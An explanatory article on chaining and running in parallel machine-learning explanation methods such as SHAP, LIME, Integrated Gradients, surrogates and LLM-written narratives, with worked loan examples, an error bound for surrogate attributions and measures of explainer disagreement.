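# Combining explanation methods for one AI model: running them in sequence, running them in parallel, and what to do when they conflict

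## What does it mean to combine explanation methods in sequence or in parallel?

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure for explaining a trained machine-learning model's output. Banks, hospitals and factories use models that nobody can understand by inspection. A neural network may hold millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a particular loan application failed. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers for such models, and people often run more than one on the same model.

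In a sequential combination, or chain, one explainer works on the output of another. In a parallel, or simultaneous, combination, several explainers work separately on the same model, and someone then shows their outputs together, compares them or merges them.

The explanations discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after training and don't change the model. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with models that people can understand directly, such as a small decision tree or a simple logistic regression. A post-hoc explainer is local if it explains a single prediction and global if it explains the model's general behaviour. It is model-agnostic if it works on any kind of model, and model-specific if it depends on the internals of one kind.

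### Ten explainers and one loan application

Suppose a bank's model takes two ratings, one for income and one for savings, and uses the lower one as the credit score. The bank lends only at a score of 2 or above. An applicant with an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3 scores 1, so the bank refuses the loan. This rule is simple enough to understand without an explainer, which makes it easy to see what each explainer does with it.

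Most of the common explainers produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. For this applicant, it is 1 for income and 0 for savings, because a slightly higher savings rating would not change the score. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which again gives 1 and 0.

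Both can mislead where the model's output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. In the bank example, if savings above a rating of 1 earned no more points, an applicant with a rating of 2 would get a gradient of zero for savings, even though savings had added a full point to the score.

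SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle from gradient maps of images. In the loan example, a little noise leaves the scores at 1 for income and 0 for savings, but the savings score rises above 0 once there is enough noise to push savings below income in some of the copies.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is the reference input against which the method measures each contribution: a black image for a picture, say, or two ratings of zero for the applicant. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ receives

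$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), income is the smaller rating at every step, so income receives the full point and savings receives nothing.

SHAP starts from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Write $F$ for the full set of features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

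$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the explainer has to simulate a missing feature, for example by replacing it with an average or a random draw from the data, which is called masking. Lundberg and Lee start from a base value, the prediction one would expect without knowing any feature, and the SHAP values together account for the difference between that base value and the actual prediction.

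If a rating of zero stands for absence in the loan case, income or savings alone gives a score of 0, and the two together give 1. The score rises only when the second rating is added, whichever it is, so the Shapley approach gives each rating one half. Integrated Gradients gave the whole point to income for the same model, applicant and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare their method, Integrated Gradients, with the Shapley approach, and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

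The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, people use KernelSHAP, which estimates the values for any model from a sample of feature sets, or TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of tree-based models to get exact values quickly.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is slightly older. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Suppose LIME switches each of the applicant's two ratings on or off, using zero for off, and weights all four combinations equally. Each rating then gets a coefficient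 of one half, but the fitted formula predicts a score of 3/4 for the applicant, whose true score is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of weights, which KernelSHAP uses, removes such mismatches and makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, so it isn't suited to two ratings. It uses the gradients flowing into the network's last convolutional layer to draw a heat map of the image regions that counted towards a class. A bank could run it on a network that checks scanned payslips.

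Some explainers return something other than a number per feature. Rule explainers return if-then statements. Anchors, for example, finds rules for individual predictions, and here it might return "if the income rating is below 2, refuse", which holds whatever the applicant's savings. A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced the outcome the person wanted, such as "with an income rating of 2, this applicant would have got the loan". A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original and explained in its place, such as a small decision tree fitted to the bank model's past decisions. LIME's linear fit is also a surrogate, but only for applicants similar to the one being explained.

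### "Stacked" and "simultaneous" use

The distinction between sequential and parallel combination comes from Cummins and colleagues. They surveyed 102 papers on explainable predictive maintenance, a field in which engineers use machine learning to forecast when equipment will fail. They sorted the papers that used several explainers without trying to pick the best one into "stacked" use, meaning one explainer after another, and "simultaneous" use. They found simultaneous use more common, and describe six such studies and one stacked study.

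The stacked study, *Explainable anomaly detection in hot rolling process* (Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, 2022), aimed to detect steel slabs that had gone through the rolling mill abnormally at a steelworks in Kraków. The researchers had no labelled examples of faults, so they used a variant of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. A slab that the network reproduces badly is probably unusual. Each slab had 20 measurements that varied along its length and 34 that did not. The network flagged 35 slabs in the test data, 1.4% of the total.

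The team used SHAP to find out which measurements contributed to an alarm. Running it on the autoencoder would have been slow, so they trained a surrogate with XGBoost, a method that builds a large collection of decision trees, and ran SHAP on that. The surrogate reached an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cummins and colleagues describe the surrogate as a way to simplify the original model, while Jakubowski and colleagues give speed as the reason. Because the team ran SHAP only on the surrogate, the SHAP values describe the autoencoder only to the extent that the surrogate matches it.

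The parallel studies instead apply each method to the model separately. Khan and colleagues tried five kinds of model for predicting how long a machine would keep running, then applied LIME and SHAP to the best one. The two explanations were similar but not the same. A second study with Jakubowski as lead author ran LIME and SHAP on five neural architectures and got different explanations. Brito and colleagues compared SHAP with a method designed for one type of anomaly detector, found that the two mostly agreed, and did not ask which was better.

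Methods can also be combined in sequence and in parallel at the same time. For example, an engineer could compare SHAP values from a surrogate with LIME values from the original model. Any difference might then come from the explainers or from the surrogate.

### Choices in building a combination

The first decision in designing a chain is what each method passes to the next. At the steelworks, the first method passed on a whole model. A method can also pass on a set of results. In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a user's question about a diabetes prediction, uses a language model to identify a suitable type of explanation, and runs a matching explainer. It runs SHAP for a contrastive question ("why this outcome and not that one?") and DiCE, a counterfactual generator, for a what-if question. A second language-model step then turns the resulting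 table of numbers or examples into sentences. Anything missing from what one step passes on stays missing in later steps. Explainers run in parallel pass nothing to each other, because each has its own access to the model.

A second choice is whether all the methods address the same question. SHAP and a counterfactual plainly do not: SHAP divides up the score the applicant got, and the counterfactual concerns a score the applicant did not get. Two attribution methods can differ just as much while their outputs look alike. Sarpong and Commey trace this to five choices inside the methods:

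- what the absence of a feature means
- which reference input the comparison uses
- along what path the method moves from the reference to the input
- which altered inputs count as nearby
- what quantity the method passes back through the layers of a network

They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question.

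Sometimes people combine explainers to answer different questions. Serradilla and colleagues, another team in the maintenance survey, used one explainer for the model's general behaviour and LIME for single predictions, so the two were not meant to match. Different readers also need different types of explanation, like the bank customer and loan officer in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024). But someone who runs several explainers as a cross-check needs them to address the same question, since otherwise a difference between them doesn't indicate a problem.

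Combinations also differ in whether they keep the methods' outputs separate or merge them. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) keep them separate in *XALIGN*. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 attributes. Their interface shows heat maps from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. It overlays each heat map with squares whose size shows how many of the forest's rules involve a given range of a feature.

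*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) ran Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on one classifier of blood-smear images and counted how many of the three supported each result. The classifier was right 73.8% of the time when no method supported the result, 81.0% with one, 84.4% with two and 89.5% with all three. But when only LIME and SHAP supported the result, accuracy was 78.8%, lower than the figure for a single supporting method, so it matters which methods agree as well as how many.

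Full merging, or aggregation, means computing one explanation from the outputs of several explainers. The obvious way to do this is to average them. In the loan example, the average of Integrated Gradients and SHAP is 3/4 for income and 1/4 for savings. This matches neither method's result, and it is hard to say what it measures.

Finally, someone has to decide how to handle conflicts between methods. Whoever chooses an aggregation formula settles them in advance. The diabetes system mostly avoids them by matching explainers to the type of question. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues leave them to the user. When all three attribution methods agreed on the attribute "other installment plans" but the rules contradicted them, they advised treating that attribute with caution and consulting domain knowledge. They also warn that agreement shows only that the methods give compatible descriptions of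 what the model learned, so the model may still be wrong or unfair.

### Two subjects with similar names

"Stacking" has an older meaning in machine learning: training one model on the predictions of others. Explaining such a stack is a separate problem from chaining explainers, because the difficulty comes from having several models, whereas a chain of explainers applies several methods to one model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts loan eligibility from a customer's statements and credit score, where the credit score is itself often the output of another company's model. The paper's method, DeepSHAP, starts at the last model and passes attributions back through the series to the original inputs, even when the institutions cannot show each other their models. The two problems overlap somewhat,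 because DeepSHAP uses a different attribution rule for each kind of model in the series.

Feeding explanations into training is also different from combining them post hoc. *XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) computes SHAP values for a first layer of models and uses them as the input features of a second-level model. In its tests, this matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification datasets with one type of second-level model, and on 14 of 17 with another. Cummins and colleagues mention a similar idea for ageing batteries, in which attributions guide training. In both cases the explanations change the model's predictions, and success is measured by whether those predictions improve. A post-hoc combination doesn't change the predictions, so it needs other measures.

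### Faithfulness, simulatability, trust and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for it only locally, around the prediction being explained, because an explanation faithful to a whole complex model would usually be too complex to read. A common test alters the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score might drop for that reason alone.

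Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. It can be low even when the explanation is correct. SHAP's half-and-half split for the loan applicant gives the exact Shapley values, but a reader who takes it to mean that income and savings matter equally will wrongly expect a higher savings rating to raise the score.

Perceived trust is the trust people report in a system, which may differ from how they act on its advice. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

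A faithful explanation can and sometimes should lower trust. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message format and have nothing to do with either subject. That is a good reason to trust the classifier less, but the explanation would have counted as a failure in a study that scored explanations by how much trust they produced.

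Users can also respond well to explanations that score low on faithfulness. Chari and colleagues asked 20 people who tried their diabetes system whether it helped them build trust in the AI, and more than 90% responded positively. But the system's written explanations scored 25% on an automatic measure of faithfulness, which checks the text against the explainer results behind it. The participants were students and researchers who worked with AI, and they could not have known from reading the text how poorly it matched those results.

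Appropriate reliance on a model also requires some independent knowledge of what it predicts, which no explanation of the model contains. A loan officer who can predict every output of the bank's model may still have no idea whether an applicant would repay, and so no way to tell when to overrule the model.

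## What happens when one explanation method works on the output of another?

People chain explanation methods because the result is quicker to compute or easier to read. The risk is that an error in an early step can carry through to the final explanation, where readers mistake it for a fact about the model. How likely this is depends largely on whether the later steps run the original model again, which some chains do at every step and others never do.

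### Surrogate, then attribution

To detect wear on the rolls of a steel mill, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Asset Degradation Process Using Variational Autoencoder and Explanations*, trained an autoencoder on coils from the earlier part of each production run, so that it would reproduce coils from the end of a run badly. They then trained a random forest of 16 trees to predict which coils the autoencoder would flag, and ran SHAP on this surrogate to make it faster. The team used the same shortcut in a related project.

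The team also tried the method on simulated jet-engine data from NASA, where the forest matched the autoencoder almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99.8%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of true cases found.) But they measured this on the data they had used to train the forest, reasoning that the forest only had to reflect those cases. On the steel mill data the score was 85%, and they acknowledge that the forest did not perform very well.

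The autoencoder at the mill also missed many of the coils it should have found. It flagged 45 of the 85 coils from the end of a production run in the evaluation data, and it raised 10 false alarms. One measurement stands out above all the others in the SHAP chart, but that chart explains a forest that only partly matches this autoencoder.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues built a similar chain for a fermentation plant in Virginia (*Methodology for contamination detection and reduction in fermentation processes using machine learning*, 2025). Their autoencoder found all 23 contaminated batches but also flagged 26 of the 223 healthy ones. It flags a batch based on the total error in reproducing it. The team split this total into one error per feature, trained an XGBoost surrogate to predict those errors, and ran SHAP on the surrogate. They point out that the SHAP values show what made a batch hard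 to reproduce, so a feature can score highly even in a healthy batch.

The researchers judged the results partly by how well they matched what engineers know about fermentation. This is a reasonable check on the whole chain, but a surrogate could pass it by using familiar warning signs that the autoencoder ignores. The plant's data had 264 features and only 246 batches, so many different surrogates could probably have fitted the errors about equally well.

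### How much error a surrogate can add

Shapley values are linear in the model, which makes the surrogate's contribution to the error easy to work out. Let $f$ be the original model, $g$ the surrogate and $r = f - g$ the residual, meaning whatever the surrogate gets wrong. As before, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. With masking, this is an average over inputs that keep the actual values for $S$ and take the other values from elsewhere in the data. Averages add up, so for every set $S$,

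$$v_f(S) = v_g(S) + v_r(S).$$

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these averages, with weights that do not depend on the model. It follows that

$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(r).$$

In words, the error in the surrogate's attributions is the attribution of the residual.

Now suppose the residual stays between $-e$ and $e$ on every input that masking creates. Then every average $v_r(S)$ also lies between $-e$ and $e$, and any two of them differ by at most $2e$. The attribution $\phi_i(r)$ is a weighted average of such differences, with positive weights that sum to 1, so

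$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2e .$$

If a credit score runs from 0 to 100 and the surrogate is always within 1 point of the original model, each attribution is off by at most 2 points. If a feature's attribution is +5 for the surrogate, its attribution for the original model must also be positive. The order of two features is also preserved if their surrogate attributions differ by more than 2 points. This is because the difference between two features' Shapley values is a weighted average of the terms $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$, so the surrogate's error in that difference is at most $2e$.

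The difficulty is that the surrogate must match the original model on every input that masking creates. People usually report R², the share of the variation in the original model's output that the surrogate reproduces on ordinary data. R² is an average, so it can be high even when the surrogate is badly wrong in a few cases. More importantly, masking produces inputs that are not ordinary, such as a 20-year-old applicant with someone else's 30-year credit history. The surrogate never had to match the model on such inputs, and R² doesn't measure whether it does.

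A surrogate can match the original model closely while using a different feature. For example, suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.98. If the original model is $f = x_1$ and the surrogate is $g = x_2$, the variance of the residual $x_1 - x_2$ is $2(1 - 0.98) = 0.04$. R² is therefore 0.96, which most people would regard as a good match.

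Consider an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Both models return 1, so comparing their predictions for this case shows no problem. Marginal SHAP masks a feature by drawing its value from the data without regard to the other feature, so on average a masked feature is 0. The outputs are:

| Features present | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
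| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SHAP therefore gives attributions of (1, 0) for the model and (0, 1) for the surrogate. The surrogate's explanation assigns all the attribution to a feature the model never uses and none to the feature that determines the model's output.

The residual is small on ordinary data because $x_2$ is nearly always close to $x_1$. When $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ usually lies between about 0.6 and 1.4. But masking pairs $x_1 = 1$ with any value of $x_2$ in the data, including −1, where the residual is 2. Correlations like this are common. For example, sensors on the same machine often rise and fall together.

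One response is to change the masking so that the explainer draws $x_2$ only from values that occur alongside $x_1 = 1$. The attributions are then (0.51, 0.49) for the model and (0.49, 0.51) for the surrogate, which almost eliminates the surrogate's error. But nearly half of the model's attribution now goes to a feature it doesn't use, so this masking doesn't show which feature the model uses.

A more direct check is to compare the surrogate with the original model on masked inputs. The attributions depend only on the averages $v_r(S)$, so the check doesn't need to find the single worst input. Another check is to run the slow explainer on the original model for a few dozen cases and compare the results with the surrogate's. Either check uses some of the time the surrogate saved, but far less than running the slow explainer on every case. Neither would reveal that the mill's autoencoder was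 missing half the late coils, because that is an error in the model itself.

### Many attributions, then clusters or rules

A surrogate chain starts with a model and produces attributions. Other chains start with attributions for hundreds or thousands of inputs and condense them into a summary a person can read.

An early example is Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. They made a heat map for each image in a class by passing the classifier's output score back through its calculations to the pixels. They then clustered the heat maps. For a classifier that recognised horses, one cluster contained photographs in which the score came from a source tag near the edge of the picture. Many of the horse photographs in the training data had this tag. Clustering only shows which heat maps resemble each other, so the team tested the tag's effect on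 the classifier by adding it to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, produce rules instead of clusters. Their method handles each class the model can predict separately:

1. Run a local explainer on each input that the model assigns to the class. Mark a feature as important if it accounts for more than 1% of the total attribution, ignoring signs.
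2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs. Keep only the "closed" sets, meaning those to which no feature could be added without losing some of the inputs. This removes redundant sets without losing information.
3. For each set, find the smallest box, with a range for each feature, that contains the inputs concerned. If the box also takes in inputs from other classes, use a small decision tree to cut it up.
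4. Pick boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining inputs. Each box becomes a rule.

Chaining can make explanations much easier to read. On HELOC, a test dataset about home-equity loans, the chain reduced 1,975 inputs, each with 23 attributions, to about 14 rules. Those rules matched the network's predictions with an F1 of 0.86. Anchors, the rule explainer from the loan example, reached 0.89 with no limit on the number of rules, but it used about 68.

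Müller and colleagues tested this on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They counted a result as complete if it had at least one rule for every class and did better than chance. CFIRE failed this test for 13 networks, while Anchors failed for 564 when limited to the same number of rules and for 65 without a limit. But the rules did not always match the networks well. CFIRE's F1 was only 0.55 on a dataset of vehicle outlines.

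The first step can use any local explainer, and the choice affects the rules. In one case, the researchers twice explained the same network, which predicted whether people would donate blood. With LIME as the first step, a recent donation appeared in the rule for people who would donate, but with Integrated Gradients it appeared only in the rule for people who would not. The two sets of rules matched the network about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895, so testing how well the rules predict would not settle which account of recent donations to believe.

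The choice of explainer did affect the scores on a small wine dataset, where rules from LIME averaged an F1 of 0.70 and rules from Integrated Gradients averaged 0.40. To handle this, CFIRE runs LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, and keeps whichever rules match the network most accurately. This guards against an explainer that leads to poor rules, as long as another leads to better ones.

Rules extracted from an explainer's output can match the network's predictions closely without preserving the explainer's results. On a breast cancer dataset, rules from LIME matched the network's predictions with an F1 of 0.95. But on average, only about 35% of the features in the rules that applied to an input were features that LIME had marked as important for that input. With KernelSHAP, the figure was 87%. Someone who cares about the explanations as well as the predictions has to measure how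 well the rules match each.

Rules are harder to write for time series, such as a heartbeat recording, because every moment is a separate feature. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) first keep the moments where LIME or SHAP gives an attribution above a threshold. They then vary the signal at all these moments together, run the original model on the altered recordings, and look for a range at each moment within which the prediction stays the same. The ranges form a rule for that recording.

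Running the model again reveals ranges that are too wide, but not a moment that the explainer wrongly left out, because that moment keeps its original value throughout. The next step can reveal such an omission. The researchers apply the rule to other recordings and calculate its coverage (the share of recordings that satisfy it) and its confidence (the share of those to which the model gives the same class). If the rule leaves out something important, other recordings will satisfy it but get a different prediction, which will lower the rule's confidence.

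This works only if the rule covers other recordings. In one heartbeat example, the rule from SHAP had 14 conditions and the rule from LIME had 36. Both had a confidence of 100% and a coverage of 2%. The researchers tested on a quarter of the dataset's 200 recordings, so 2% is a single recording, presumably the one that the rule was meant to explain, and a confidence of 100% means very little. The rule from Anchors had only two conditions, with a confidence of 90% and a coverage of 20%. Its confidence is lower, but it was measured on ten recordings instead of one.

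### Attribution, then a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses attributions to find counterfactuals. It focuses on data with thousands of features, of which any one person has only a few. Its example is a model that predicts a user's gender from the films the user has watched. If the model predicts that Sam is male, a counterfactual is a small set of films Sam has watched, such as *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*, without which the prediction would have been different.

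LIME-C and SHAP-C rank the films with LIME and SHAP respectively, then remove the highest-ranked film and run the model again. If the prediction hasn't changed, they remove the next film as well, and continue until it does. This avoids trying every combination of films, which would take far too long. The user gets a few film titles instead of a long list of weights.

The chain stops only when the original model changes its prediction, so a bad ranking can't produce a false counterfactual of this kind. A bad ranking can still make the counterfactual longer than necessary or prevent the chain from finding one.

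The loan applicant from the earlier example shows how an unnecessary feature can end up in the answer. SHAP gave income and savings half a point each. A version of the chain that raises ratings, instead of removing features, might raise savings first, which leaves the score at 1, and then income, which brings it to 2. It would then report that the applicant needed both. The remedy is to undo each change in turn and check whether the outcome still holds, which here would remove savings from the answer.

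This remedy doesn't always work. For example, a spam filter might give a message 5 points if it contains "winner" or "prize" or both, add 2 points for "free", and block the message at 6 points. A message with all three words scores 7. With the absence of a word as the baseline, SHAP gives 2.5 points each to "winner" and "prize" and 2 to "free". The chain removes "winner", which changes nothing, and then "prize", which lowers the score to 2. Putting back either word would block the message again, so both removals seem necessary. But removing only "free" would have lowered the score to 5 and let the message through.

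SEDC, the older method that Ramon and colleagues compared with theirs, uses no attributions. It tries removing single features first and builds on the most promising results, so it would find "free" immediately. But if "winner" and "prize" were each enough to block the message, removing any one word would have no effect, and SEDC would have nothing to guide its search. SHAP would still rank those two words highest.

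In tests on 13 datasets, SEDC was usually the fastest, but it was slow in some cases and found no counterfactual for some nonlinear models. LIME-C and SHAP-C had low, stable running times and found reasonable counterfactuals, though not always the shortest. SHAP-C had difficulty when one class was much rarer than the other. The researchers considered LIME-C a good alternative to SEDC. Running both and taking the shorter counterfactual seems sensible, since the original model has already confirmed each one.

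### Attribution, then a written account

Language models can label the internal features that other methods find in a neural network, and they can turn attributions into written explanations, as in the diabetes system. Written explanations are much easier to read than raw attributions. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, compares written explanations with raw SHAP output on criteria meant to reflect how people judge explanations. The written explanations scored 0.81 overall, compared with 0.56 for SHAP, and 0.79 for ease of understanding, compared with 0.27. The features they mentioned carried 94% of the SHAP attribution, so they left out fairly little.

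The 94% figure measures only which features an account mentions. An account could mention every feature and still get the direction of each one's effect wrong. The readability scores also don't show whether clinicians make better decisions with these accounts. Testing that would require a study of clinicians.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked the directions of the features' effects. They trained a credit-risk model, made up of five smaller models, on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ran SHAP and LIME on the whole model, so there was no surrogate to cause errors. They put the two methods' scores on a common scale, averaged them, and gave the four highest-ranked features to Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Phi-2 to explain the prediction in two or three sentences. It included whether each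 of the four features raised or lowered the risk, the applicant's details, and a list of the features that mattered most in general.

They then applied three checks to the resulting text:

- *membership*: whether every feature in the text was among the four in the prompt
- *direction*: whether the text had each feature raising or lowering the risk correctly
- *coverage*: whether the text mentioned the most important feature

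The text failed all three. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, with a score of +0.33, but the text did not mention it. The text attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and plans for a venture. Of these, only housing raised the estimated risk. Age (−0.01), income (−0.06) and the venture (−0.07) reduced it. Age was in the applicant's details but was not among the four features that the language model was supposed to use.

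So the text misstated three of the four directions, but Pratama and Tseng audited only this case and say it gives no failure rate. It does show that careful instructions, a short list of features and a setting that removes randomness from the output are not enough to prevent such errors. Removing randomness only makes the model repeat the same mistake every time.

The SHAP and LIME results behind the text also differed. Their overall rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's first feature, owning a home, was eleventh for SHAP. The rank correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, so the two methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. With so few features, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Part of the difference may also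 come from the samples, since SHAP used 100 applicants and LIME used 50.

Pratama and Tseng think that unstable attributions contributed to the failure. They found that income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, and they note that the prompt did not mention this. This seems unlikely to explain the reversed directions, because a feature can legitimately raise the risk for one applicant and lower it for another, and the prompt gave the direction for this applicant. More convincingly, they also suggest that the language model had learned that young borrowers and new ventures are risky, and that this outweighed the numbers in the prompt.

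*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a larger study, found the same pattern in several language models by comparing written accounts with the SHAP values behind them on several datasets. In 86% of the errors about a feature's direction, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for an unfavourable decision. Accuracy on direction was lowest for the German Credit dataset, mainly because of three facts that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. In a third of the cases in a dataset of student results, the top three features all favoured passing, but two Mistral models described some of them as risks.

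Rank errors were milder, since in 82% of them the account had the right three features in the wrong order. The two most expensive models in the study were also the most accurate, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 best on direction and rank, and GPT-4.1 best on the features' values. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, and Phi-2 is very small by current standards. But the errors follow from particular facts about a person, and some of those facts are more common in some social groups, so those groups get more false explanations.

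These errors are fairly easy to catch, because the language model received the correct answers in a table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component turns mismatches into specific corrections for the next draft. Pratama and Tseng recommend a simpler system that switches to a fixed template if the text fails a check.

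Pratama and Tseng say their checks need no further model calls, which is true of the comparison itself, but something first has to work out which direction a sentence implies. "Income was a factor in this decision" implies neither direction, and a component that reads the text can also make mistakes. It would be easier to have the language model give a direction for each feature in a fixed format alongside the prose, though someone would still have to make sure that the two matched.

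Other information is lost before the writing begins, so comparing the text with its prompt cannot reveal the loss. On average, the top four features accounted for 72% of an applicant's total attribution, so the prompt left out more than a quarter. A previous default ranked sixteenth out of 17 features because the model got most of that information from the lender's loan grade, which already takes past defaults into account. An explanation that omits a previous default could therefore be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about why the lender refused.

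### Testing the end of the chain against the model

Passing the check at one link is no evidence that the earlier links are accurate. Suppose a language model receives the surrogate's attributions from the example above, where the original model is $f = x_1$ and the surrogate is $g = x_2$. It writes that the high value of $x_2$ raised the output, which matches the attributions. The text passes the checks for membership, direction and coverage, but it is false because the original model ignores $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ and running the original model would expose the error.

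This suggests testing the final explanation directly on the original model, whatever the steps in between. For Pratama and Tseng's applicant, that would mean running the credit model again with a smaller loan and then with a different income. A few extra runs take little time, even for a model too slow to explain fully with SHAP.

The test needs some care because an attribution doesn't show how every possible change would affect the score. In the loan example, SHAP gave savings half a point, although a higher savings rating would not raise the score. Lowering savings to the baseline of 0 tests this attribution, and it takes the score from 1 to 0. Changing one feature at a time can also create unrealistic inputs, as masking does.

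A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which step caused it. Finding that step requires the output of every step: the surrogate's predictions, the attributions, the prompt and the text. Pratama and Tseng could trace the reversed directions to the language model because they had kept the attributions from the same run. A bank that stored only the final letter to the applicant could discover that the letter was wrong but would have to rebuild the chain to learn why.

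## How often do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction?

Running explanation methods in parallel keeps one method's errors out of the others, but the results often conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) asked data scientists what they regard as a conflict, turned their answers into six measures, and applied these to six explanation methods. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the data, the pair of methods and the measure.

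### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used explainers such as LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. These figures count people, so they don't show what share of predictions explainers disagree on.

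The interviewees named four kinds of disagreement:

- The explanations have different top features (21 people). Most look at the top five to ten.
- A top feature counts towards the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other (19 people). One interviewee had seen this happen with a past bankruptcy in a loan refusal.
- The top features come in a different order (18 people).
- Two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places (16 people).

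Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, and 24 of the 25 said that values from different explainers are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model while SHAP divides up a prediction. If LIME fits its model to income in dollars, for example, the coefficient is the change in score per dollar, so it could be 0.00001 while the SHAP value is 0.2 without the two conflicting.

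### Six measures of agreement

The measures therefore use only the rank and sign of each feature. Suppose two explainers give these attributions for one loan applicant, where a positive number favours approval and a larger number, ignoring its sign, means a higher rank:

| Feature | Explainer A | Rank in A | Explainer B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.30 | 1 | −1.9 | 1 |
| Debt | −0.24 | 2 | −0.8 | 4 |
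| Savings | +0.15 | 3 | −1.1 | 3 |
| Age | −0.09 | 4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Job tenure | +0.06 | 5 | +1.4 | 2 |
| Loan size | −0.02 | 6 | −0.1 | 6 |

Four of the measures look only at the top $k$ features of each explanation. With $k = 4$:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ that the two lists have in common. Both include income, debt and savings, so it is 3/4.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Income is first in both and savings third, so it is 2/4.
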